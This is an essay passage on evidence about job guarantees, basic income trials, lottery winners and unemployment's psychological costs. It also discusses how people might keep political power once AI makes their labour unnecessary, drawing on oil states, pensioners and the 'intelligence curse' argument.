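Ninety years after Jahoda's study of Marienthal, the public employment service of Lower Austria ran a job guarantee in the same place. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. Full-time jobs paid at least the minimum that unions and employers had negotiated, around €1,500 a month. Participants could refuse the job without losing their benefits, but none refused.

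Werner V., who was 60 and had several degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. The scheme gave him work documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history. They chose one of each pair at random to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had jobs, they surveyed both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, well-being was 0.73 in the early group and 0.58 in the group still waiting. They also measured each of Jahoda's functions, along with financial strain:

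| Measure (higher is better) | Waiting group | Early group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Only the first two gains were clearly different from zero, though activity came close. Kasy and Lehner average the six measures into one index, which rose by 0.108. Freedom from financial strain accounts for 31% of that rise, so a good part of the apparent gain in the hidden benefits of work came from money. Time structure, the first thing people tend to mention about unemployment, improved least.

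The trial did not separate the effects of work from those of pay. Average income was €888 a month in the waiting group and €1,280 in the early group. Kasy and Lehner think the extra €390 is unlikely to explain such large effects, and cite studies in which cash did little for well-being. But Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), which they also wrote, reports a German trial in which cash greatly improved mental health, so the extra money may explain more of the effects in Marienthal than they allowed.

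Depression, anxiety and physical health did not clearly improve, but with only about 20 completed surveys in each group, the trial could have detected only a large change. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) found that another temporary job guarantee had no measurable short-run effect on health. A job may improve people's standing and spirits more than their health, or health may take longer to recover.

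Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Before starting work, members of the waiting group rated their social status higher than the unemployed in those towns did (0.61 compared with 0.50). They did not yet have wages or a working day, but they knew a job was coming. A year later, most of the participants' gains had lasted.

According to the version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the guarantee cost €237 per participant each month and raised participants' income by €102, so giving them that money directly would have been cheaper. The other €135 is worth paying if participants value recognition and having something to do that much, and the fact that they all accepted suggests that many of them do.

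People could turn these jobs down without penalty, and the jobs were often fitted to their health and interests. That people accepted them is relevant to the comparison with servitude, because it shows that some people want work under a manager even when nobody forces them into it, though not that people need to be forced.

### Retirement and the loss of stigma

Retired people also lose the routine, contacts and activity of a job, and most of them cope. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German surveys that followed the same people for years. Life satisfaction hardly changed when employed people retired, but it rose substantially when long-term unemployed people did. Retirement gave the unemployed little or no extra income and no more to do than before, but they were no longer expected to work.

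This is hard to explain if the misery of unemployment comes mainly from lost structure and activity. A 64-year-old who is unemployed in May and a pensioner in June has equally empty days in both months. Much of the harm seems to come from not doing what others think one should be doing, which also fits the refugees' concern for their place in the family.

Retirement harms some people. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, found that American men's death rate jumps by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim a public pension. Only a minority stop working at that age, so the effect on those who do may be considerably larger. But Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Retirement on Mortality*, found that male Dutch civil servants who took up a temporary offer of early retirement were less likely to die in the next five years. Unlike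 a clerk who loses a job at 35, the Dutch men could choose whether to stop working, and retirees have usually had decades to plan and see most of their friends retire at around the same time.

### What a replacement income would leave

Enough money would make up for the lost earnings themselves. The basic income of $18,000 a year described earlier would cover the whole loss for someone who had earned up to $72,000 and found another job at 25% less pay, ignoring the taxes needed to fund it. Someone who had earned $50,000 and never found another job would still be $32,000 a year short. Automation would leave many more people permanently out of work than a mill closure does, because there would be fewer new jobs to find.

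The studies of benefits and of displaced men's pay suggest that a lasting income would prevent a substantial share of the damage to health, perhaps most of it where people now lose medical care or fall into debt. It would probably do less to prevent the sudden rise in suicides and drinking, which occurred in Sweden despite its benefits. It would do least to relieve the feeling of being useless. No study supports a single percentage for how much harm an income would prevent, because none has tested replacing displaced workers' whole wage indefinitely.

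That feeling of uselessness depends on what other people do. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also out of work. If hardly anyone had a job, not having one might carry no more shame than retirement does now. As Economics for Inclusive Prosperity points out in its brief, a basic income for everyone would also carry less stigma than a benefit for people who have failed to find work.

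Marienthal and the camps give some reason to doubt this hopeful view, because joblessness was normal in both places. In the second Rohingya trial, only 7.6% of the refugees had found any paid work in the previous month, yet a paid job still raised their spirits and a cash payment mostly did not. But people in both places were poor, and they still expected men to provide for their families even though the jobs had disappeared.

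Even such strong expectations about who should earn can change, sometimes quickly. In *Household Preferences for Women's Employment*, Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (2026) went back to the couples fifteen months later and offered each household a single short job. Men whose wives had worked for six weeks in the trial were 26 percentage points more likely to want their wives to have it than men who had worked themselves.

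The need for an imposed routine may be partly learned. According to *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, people in modern societies grow so used to the timetables of nurseries, schools and employers that they cannot organise their own time when a job ends. People who had grown up without such timetables might manage better.

Today's evidence probably applies quite well to the first people who lose office work to machines, because they, like every adult in these studies, will have grown up in a world where people were supposed to work, and most of their neighbours will still have jobs. It suggests that they would need an income first and, in many cases, something to do that other people recognised as useful. The evidence is a much weaker guide to how their grandchildren would feel, because they may grow up without that expectation.

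## What people do when their income does not depend on a job

People who receive money without having to work for it can choose whether to keep their jobs. This makes them a better test of how far wage labour depends on need than displaced workers, most of whom lose jobs they wanted to keep. If wage labour depends entirely on need, a secure income should lead many people to quit, or at least to turn down the worst jobs. Researchers have looked for this in trials of unconditional payments, in Alaska's oil dividend and among lottery winners. In rich countries, they have mostly found that people work somewhat less and stay in much the same kinds of job.

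### How much less people work

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, in a trial led by the research organisation OpenResearch. For three years, 1,000 participants chosen at random received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

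According to the revised results of January 2026, recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which averaged 30.3 hours. They were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Leaving out the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Since they got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year, the change in income per extra dollar was

−1,800 / 11,400 ≈ −0.16.

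Each dollar given to a recipient reduced their other income by 16 cents. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did, so the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

In Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, a charity paid people who lived alone and had modest incomes €1,200 a month for three years, starting in 2021. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people. Practically the same share of each group was in work. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and some moved from full-time to part-time jobs, but chance could explain both differences. The results can rule out only employment effects larger than about five percentage points, so they do not contradict the American ones.

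Finland's trial of 2017–18 changed the conditions on people's benefits more than the amount. The government replaced the basic unemployment benefits of 2,000 people with an unconditional €560 a month. They no longer had to look for work, and they could keep the money if they found a job. Bernhard and colleagues cite an analysis by Verho and colleagues (2022) that found no effect on employment. Recipients did work about six days more than the control group in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the unconditional payment.

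American officials have tried the opposite, making food aid depend on work. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026) compared counties that brought back work requirements with counties that did not. It found no significant effect on employment and ruled out effects larger than 4% of the starting level. In both countries, changing the official pressure to take a job seems to have made little difference to employment.

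Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023) puts the dividend at around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for the average household. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. It found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

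Lotteries provide much larger sums. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish winners earned less for years afterwards. The yearly reduction was about 1.1% of the prize, so somebody who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor less a year. Golosov and colleagues (2024) found a stronger response among American winners, who earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. People who stopped working altogether accounted for roughly half of that reduction.

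Results from smaller American pilots look more favourable. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those trials paid 500 people or more, and small trials can easily overestimate or underestimate an effect.

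*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), the Economic Security Project's review of more than 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation campaigns for such payments, and some of the pilots had no randomised control group. Low-paid Americans' wages were rising quickly in these years even without a basic income, so those pilots cannot show how much of any improvement came from the cash.

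### Small sums, large sums and sums that stop

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the payments. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on. It also goes to everyone in the state, and Jones and Marinescu think residents' extra spending creates jobs in local businesses, which would offset any fall in people's willingness to work. The OpenResearch payments went to too few people to have this effect on Dallas or Chicago.

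In both the OpenResearch trial and Golosov and colleagues' study, people with higher incomes cut back on work more, perhaps because they had more hours to spare or less urgent uses for the money.

The payments were also temporary, and a permanent payment of the same size might have reduced work more. An office cleaner who quits when a three-year payment begins will need a job again in year four and will have to explain the gap. Recipients in the OpenResearch study seem to have thought about this. Their employment fell further behind the control group's in the second and third years, then began to catch up as the end approached and they looked harder for work. In the German trial, too, the shift away from full-time work was concentrated in the middle.

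But in other ways, people did not treat the money as purely temporary. The American recipients saved very little of it, though they would have saved about 90% if they had spread it evenly over their lives, as economists' standard model assumes. They may have found it easier to cut their spending again than to get back a job they had left.

### Whether people refuse bad jobs

The comparison with servitude depends more on the kind of work people give up than on the number of hours. Philosophers who argue for giving people the means to refuse a job predict that people with those means will avoid bad employers. Vivalt and colleagues looked for this effect using 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, training, stability and daily experience at work.

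The trial found no improvement in job quality, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small one. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower for recipients, and a gain of more than 58 cents was very unlikely. If those who stopped working had mainly left the worst jobs, the average quality of the remaining jobs should have risen a little, but it did not. Economists who forecast the results had expected higher wages.

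Recipients took longer to find work, with an average spell without a job 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to apply for at least one job, but sent fewer applications. They were also somewhat more likely to insist on interesting work or flexible hours, though that result could be due to chance because the researchers asked so many questions. It looks as if the extra $1,000 a month let some people be choosier, but the jobs open to them stayed much the same.

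One small result does fit the servitude comparison. Participants reported through a phone app whom they were with during the day, and the only clear change was that recipients spent less time with their boss. That change was no longer clear once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

In theory, a basic income could help either side when workers and employers bargain. Bernhard and colleagues show this with a model in which the two divide what a job produces, and the worker's strength depends on how bearable life would be without it. Suppose both sides have equal bargaining power, and satisfaction from money grows with its square root. In a simple version of the model that ignores the future, each extra euro of basic income raises the total value of the worker's basic income, pay and working conditions by

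½ + 1/(4√*b*),

where *b* is the basic income in the model's own units. When *b* is 0.04, the worker gains €1.75, because the employer has to add 75 cents. When *b* is 1, the worker gains only 75 cents and the employer keeps the rest. A small payment matters most to people with no other money, so it makes it easier for them to walk away. Once the payment is large, more cash does little for somebody without a job, whereas an employee can use it to accept lower pay in return for better conditions. That makes the job relatively more attractive, and the employer can take advantage of it.

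The German trial found no clear change in recipients' willingness to leave their jobs. On average, recipients said they would quit if their pay fell by 10.6%, compared with 10.8% in the control group. If anything, recipients moved to new employers less often, and they sent fewer job applications, about one every six months against 1.5 in the control group. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients nevertheless became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the trial. Some may have improved their existing jobs by working fewer hours.

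That would also help explain why Americans left work altogether while Germans reduced their hours. German law gives most employees outside small firms a right to part-time work. Many low-paid American jobs offer little choice of hours, and someone who cannot cut their hours from forty to thirty may stop working instead. Before the OpenResearch trial began, 44% of its employed participants wanted to work more or fewer hours.

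### Leaving wage labour in Kenya

The clearest evidence of people leaving wage labour comes from rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month for twelve years. In other villages, adults got the same monthly amount for two years, or a lump sum similar to the two-year total. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of these villages and a control group after about two years, when all three groups of recipients had received similar amounts.

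Households promised twelve years of payments worked about 100 fewer hours a year for wages than the control group, which averaged 1,032 hours. The whole reduction came from farm labour. They also worked about 96 more hours in their own non-farm businesses, mostly small shops, so total work did not fall. The Knights of Labor wanted something close to this for American workers, but through cooperatives rather than family businesses.

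Villages with the twelve-year promise gained about ten more businesses each than control villages, compared with three in the two-year villages, although that difference could be due to chance. A family that expects ten more years of payments can risk its savings on a shop, and knows its neighbours will have money to spend there. The lump sum produced about fifteen extra businesses but no clear fall in wage work.

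Wages rose for hired farm and construction workers in these villages. The lowest pay villagers would accept for work on a public project also rose, but by much less. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that wages rose mainly because employers had more business and wanted more workers, and only partly because villagers had become less willing to work for others.

Cash payments may affect work differently in poor countries because workers there often lack money for tools or stock and cannot borrow it. A small payment can make work more rewarding for a would-be shopkeeper in Kenya. Vivalt and colleagues found that American recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but few of them did. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reports on a review that fits this explanation. The review covered 115 studies of unconditional cash in low-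 and middle-income countries and found that recipients on average worked more.

### What people did with the time, and how they felt

The American recipients used most of their extra time for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work, and they earned no more degrees. Vivalt and colleagues point out that recipients could have kept working the same hours and had more to spend, so their choice is evidence of what they value. German recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and slept somewhat longer.

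The two trials had different results for wellbeing. In America, recipients were happier than the control group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. In Germany, life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and mental health by 0.31. About 91% of the overall improvement remained when Bohmann and colleagues surveyed people 6 and 18 months after the last payment.

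They suggest that German recipients felt more in control because they lived alone and could spend the whole payment as they liked, while the American money went to households averaging three people. Germans also have nearly universal health insurance. The Americans were poorer, so one might have expected the money to help them more. Perhaps a payment brings lasting relief only when the rest of a person's life is fairly secure, but neither trial can test this.

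A permanent gain in wealth can have lasting effects on well-being too. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. In Kenya, the twelve-year payments reduced depression but made people feel less in control of their lives.

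### How people feel about their jobs

In a 2013 Gallup poll, 68% of employed Americans said they would keep working if they won $10 million, but only 44% said they would stay in their current job. The question was hypothetical, and people may have given the answer that sounded respectable. Even so, about a quarter of these workers apparently wanted to keep working but in a different job.

People are less positive about work when researchers ask them how they feel while they are doing it. Bryson and MacKerron (2017), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used a phone app that asked tens of thousands of people in Britain at random moments how they felt and what they were doing. Of 40 activities, only being ill in bed ranked below paid work for mood. People's mood at work also depended on where they were and whom they were with.

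Low mood at work is consistent with the evidence that losing a job makes people miserable, because a job can be worth having for its pay and standing even if most of its hours are unpleasant. Low mood makes it more plausible that people need some reward for working. It does not show that the reward has to be money, since more than half of the Rohingya refugees in the camp trial chose to work an extra week without pay.

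In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that a large share of jobs are so pointless that even the people who do them cannot justify them. He thought such jobs were especially common in administration, finance and corporate law. People who consider their work useless probably do it for the money, so if Graeber were right, financial need would explain a good deal of office work. His main statistical support was a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

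Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) tested Graeber's claim in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, using large surveys of European workers. Only 4.8% of workers in 2015 said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from 7.8% in 2005. Refuse collectors and cleaners, whose work Graeber considered obviously useful, were more likely than average to feel useless. Bad management and a lack of respect predicted the feeling better than the type of job did.

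The gap between 37% and 4.8% arises partly because the surveys asked different questions. A payroll clerk may do useful work for colleagues without thinking it contributes much to the world. Walo (2023) found in *'Bullshit' After All?* that 19% of American workers rarely or never thought their work was useful to society, and that people in finance, sales and administration were more likely to say so even when their working conditions were similar to those of other workers. Graeber seems to have been right about some occupations but to have greatly exaggerated the numbers. The European results are more relevant to servitude because they suggest that how a boss treats people can affect whether their work feels worthwhile.

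### How much work depends on need

People work less when they have more money, so they must do some of their work because they need the money. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose somebody who earns $36,000 a year receives the basic income of $18,000 discussed earlier. At the OpenResearch rate of 16 cents per dollar, they would earn $2,880 less, or 8%. At the American lottery winners' rate of 50 cents, they would earn $9,000 less, or 25%, so most paid work would continue in either case.

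The real effect could be larger, because the money that takes someone past the point where they can live without a job may matter more than the money before it. The OpenResearch payment stayed below that point for most people. The German payment was probably close to it, since an income of €1,100 a month was only slightly below the poverty line in 2021. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that nobody became unemployed because of the payment. This is the best evidence in these trials that people want more from a job than survival, but it comes from 107 people who knew the money would stop.

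People who keep their jobs may also do so because everyone around them has one. A lottery winner who quit would have few people to spend weekdays with. If most of their friends had stopped working too, keeping the job might be much less appealing.

The trials also do not show what employers would do if everyone could refuse a job. The German study had 107 recipients in a country of over 80 million, so a firm that lost one could easily hire somebody else. Even in Kenya, where whole villages received money, total wage employment did not fall, apparently because workers from outside took the jobs villagers had left. If those workers had also had a secure income, farmers might have had to pay more, treat people better, buy machines or leave land unused. Charities funded these trials with donations, whereas a national scheme would need taxes, which could also change how much people worked.

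A world in which most people live without wages would differ from all of these experiments. To test it properly, researchers would have to pay everyone in a country, including children who had never expected to need a job, for decades after machines had taken over most of the work.

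## What power people keep when their labour is not needed

Anyone who paid a whole country for decades would gain a good deal of power over it. Workers today have some power because they can refuse to do work that employers and governments need. People who live on such payments may have nothing comparable to withhold.

### What workers can withhold

An employer who loses one worker can usually hire another, so quitting is a weak threat unless many people make it together, as they do in a strike. Suppose a port's dockworkers bring in $100,000 a day and receive $60,000 of it in wages. The owner keeps $40,000, so that is what each day of a strike costs. Now suppose the owner can rent machines that do the same work for $70,000 a day. The owner still makes $30,000 during a strike, so each day costs only $10,000, which is

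*cost of the machines* − *wages*.

By striking, the dockworkers can raise their pay to $70,000 but no higher. At that pay the machines cost no more than the crew, so a strike costs the owner nothing. This limit is much like the ceiling on wages in Restrepo's model of full automation.

American dockworkers used their power to strike while employers still needed their labour. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years, and later a contract that restricts automation. Workers whom machines have already replaced cannot do the same. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI will make organising labour both harder and more necessary.

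Governments need workers too, partly for their taxes. In 1990 millions of people in Britain refused to pay the poll tax, a flat charge on nearly every adult, and a year later the government announced plans to scrap the tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even basic state functions depend on most people complying without force. They add that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If most revenue came from AI companies, a tax strike by everyone else would hardly matter, and the government would have less financial reason to educate them.

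Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In February 1917 troops in Petrograd mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. How many soldiers a ruler needs depends on the weapons. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an ancient example. Bronze weapons were so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors had them, and they dominated everyone else. Iron could arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

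Autonomous weapons could reverse that change, because a few people could command them without persuading thousands of others to obey. Dario Amodei lists swarms of such weapons and AI-powered mass surveillance among the tools that autocracies could use against their own citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Officials can also resist orders, though less openly than soldiers. A clerk, for example, can delay an unjust eviction or warn the family. Because AI is better at office work than at physical work, clerks may lose that power before police officers do.

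### Why institutions might stop serving people

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools, honest courts and decent roads because they make its citizens more productive, while one funded by oil gains much less from them. Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the "resource curse", and Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" once AI can replace most labour.

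They expect it to be worse than the original. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to drill, guard and administer. AI keeps improving and could do all of that work. Competition would also discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody powerful would have a financial reason to pay for the schools.

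Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone being greedy. They think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

As AI replaces people, the second reason fades and the first weakens with it. Firms that keep slow human managers lose to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Politicians still win elections, but they increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain them. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying for further automation.

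Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share the proceeds of automation would move the problem to the state, which would then have "gained economic leverage over humans". In the milder of two outcomes they describe, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the other, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, society slides towards disaster with little opposition, but people usually organise against changes that threaten them, often early. A rumour can empty a sound bank because customers act on what they expect, and fear of AI could likewise change politics before most jobs have gone. The dockworkers' contract is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect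 AI companies to use their wealth to shape opinion and policy. Jedlička's objection seems right about the next few years, while people still have labour to withhold, but less convincing about a time when they no longer do.

### What oil states show

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

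Oil income therefore does not force a government to neglect its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* overstates the case when it says that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. But if Oman's ruler provided clinics because he feared his people, the example is little reassurance about AI. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to make revolts much easier to prevent, and they note that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop sharing when he is no longer afraid.

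One proposed warning sign is where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This measure can't be enough by itself, because Norway and Congo have almost the same share, yet Norway has a public fund worth over $300,000 per citizen while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

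The usual explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Some political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries from long before they found oil and concluded in 2011 that it generally does not. *Resolving the automation paradox* also treats Norway as an exception among mineral-rich countries, many of which have monarchs or oligarchs in charge.

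However, Norway is a weaker test of the two arguments than it looks, because its government still raises about 70% of its revenue from other sources and most Norwegians of working age have jobs. Its example shows that a democracy can survive a huge windfall, but not that one can survive when the state no longer depends on its citizens.

Qatar, where migrants do almost all the work, comes closer. Its citizens are well paid but have little say in how the country is run. Qatar held its first national legislative elections in 2021 and abolished them by referendum in 2024. This looks much like the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it suggests that outcome could be quite comfortable.

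### What pensioners show

Governments have long made large payments to pensioners, even though they do not need pensioners' work. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed to cut pensions for Americans who retired early, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 96 votes to 0 within about a week. Older people vote in large numbers. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

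But pensioners have allies whose labour is still needed. Workers expect to retire one day, and many would have to support their own parents if pensions disappeared. Most people also think pensioners have earned the money. Somebody born in 2050 who never had a job could not say they had earned their income, and there might be few workers left to take their side.

Votes also protect pensions only while the government can pay them. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because its foreign lenders demanded it, even though Greek pensioners could vote. A country that depended on foreign AI companies might be in a similar position.

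### When there is only one payer

A job can leave people freer than dependence on payments does, which reverses part of the comparison between jobs and servitude. An accountant who dislikes one employer can look for another, but someone who lives on a basic income from a single government cannot simply collect it from a different one. They could try to emigrate, but Drago and Laine point out that countries admit immigrants mainly because they work. A country that no longer needed workers would have little reason to admit another recipient.

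Under the definition of slavery that the Knights of Labor borrowed from Algernon Sidney, a payer that can stop paying people whenever it likes dominates them, even if it is kind. Recipients would still differ from indentured servants, because nobody would tell them when to get up or what to do all day, and they would have more freedom in daily life than most employees. But the servant's master at least wanted the work and lost money if the servant died or ran away, while a payer that got nothing from recipients would save money if they left.

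The danger depends on the conditions attached to the payment and on who can change them. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into the American pension system for nineteen years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension of $55.60 a month. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension five to four, ruling that his contributions gave him no property right to the money. An employer could also have dismissed Nestor for his politics, but Nestor could then have looked for another employer.

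Governments can also decide who counts as a recipient. Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship since 2024, and they can lose benefits reserved for citizens as a result. Some conditions, such as living in the country, give officials little power over anyone's opinions, but a rule that recipients must be "of good character" gives them a lot.

A company would be a riskier payer in some ways, since recipients could not vote out its directors. It might also pay in credits for its own services, like the tickets that Louisiana's sugar workers could spend only at plantation stores.

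### Collier's courtiers

People with a secure income would still need the respect of others. Collier asks what happens when they cannot get it through work, and looks for answers in groups whose standing did not come from work.

The courtiers of Louis XIV got land and posts through connections. The duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote the most famous memoirs of life at Versailles, spent much of his time on disputes such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes showed support for a faction.

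Collier finds a milder version in *Women of the Upper Class*, Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of rich women in a Midwestern city. They did not need jobs and spent much of their time raising money for hospitals and the opera. One admitted that a lot of it was "busy work". Another, who had married into one of the city's oldest families twenty years earlier, still called herself an outsider.

The third group, Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the late 1950s, did have jobs but thought little about them. Their lives revolved around relatives and childhood friends, who might bully a boy for doing too well at school.

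Collier concludes that societies built on personal ties tend to be conformist and suspicious of outsiders. Paid work lets people support themselves without the favour of relatives or patrons, and win respect for what they do. Adam Smith thought this also improved friendship, because people no longer needed their friends to survive. Collier fears that without work, people would depend on each other's approval even if they had plenty to eat.

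The three groups do not support this equally well. The courtiers had to please one man to get on, but people receiving an automatic payment would not have to please anybody. The rich women are a closer match for people with a secure income, and Collier describes their life as small rather than bad. But their money came mostly through husbands and families, who could expect something in return, while a basic income would go to each individual. The West Enders had wages and still conformed, so a job is evidently not enough to make people independent, although those who wanted a different life could leave by finding office work.

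The West End's political weakness is more worrying. When Boston decided to demolish the neighbourhood, residents failed to organise against the plan because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them. They had close friends and large families but no unions or clubs of their own. If people without jobs spent their time mainly with friends and family, they might find it just as hard to resist a cut in their income.

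### What has to be in place first

People with no labour to withhold could still vote. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) thinks AI could make votes more effective, because citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against what those politicians said before. But a vote matters only if the losers leave office, and that has always depended partly on soldiers and officials who would refuse to help them stay. Legal limits on automated police and armies therefore have to be in place before a government can rule without human ones, because afterwards the people who controlled the machines would have to agree to give up their advantage.

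Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that AI could concentrate power and undermine political institutions, and wants to strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. A city council with its own revenue and elected leaders could at least object if the national government stopped paying the city's residents.

A constitutional right to an income would make the payment harder to withdraw, but the wording matters. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the rest. A candidate who promised to restore the full amount won the governorship in 2018, but could not get the legislature to return to the old formula.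 Alaskans still receive a dividend, so their votes have given it some protection, though less than a constitutional guarantee might have.

Drago and Laine would rather spread ownership than rely on transfers, so that people have power that does not depend on the state. They imagine each person owning AI systems that earn money for them. The state would tax this income, so it would still depend on its citizens for revenue. This would restore some of the citizens' old power only if owners could switch the systems off, because a government that could seize and run them would not need the owners' cooperation.

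Property is safer than a payment in one respect, because courts usually require a government to compensate people whose property it takes. But owners can lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution while power passed to factory owners. A family with a fixed set of shares could likewise fall behind as new companies grew.

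Income from several independent payers would come closest to replacing the freedom to change employers. Suppose someone received $18,000 a year in equal parts from a national basic income, a regional fund and their own investments. If one stopped, they would still have $12,000, which would give them time to go to court or campaign. This would work only if the payers were truly independent. In 2022 the Canadian government had banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests by truck drivers, without a court order. A federal court later found that the government had not been justified in using the emergency law that allowed this. Someone whose three incomes all went into one frozen account would have lost access to all of them.

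Limits on automated force, working elections and courts, and a legal claim to either income or ownership are more urgent than the size of a basic income or the tax rate, because people can best insist on them while employers and governments still need their work. A legislature can raise a basic income or change a tax rate later, provided voters can still make it do so. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* think people should prepare now. Drago and Laine also want to develop AI that works alongside people for as long as possible, mainly to buy time. They worry that if automation arrived within a single election cycle, voters might not be able to react before they lost their leverage.

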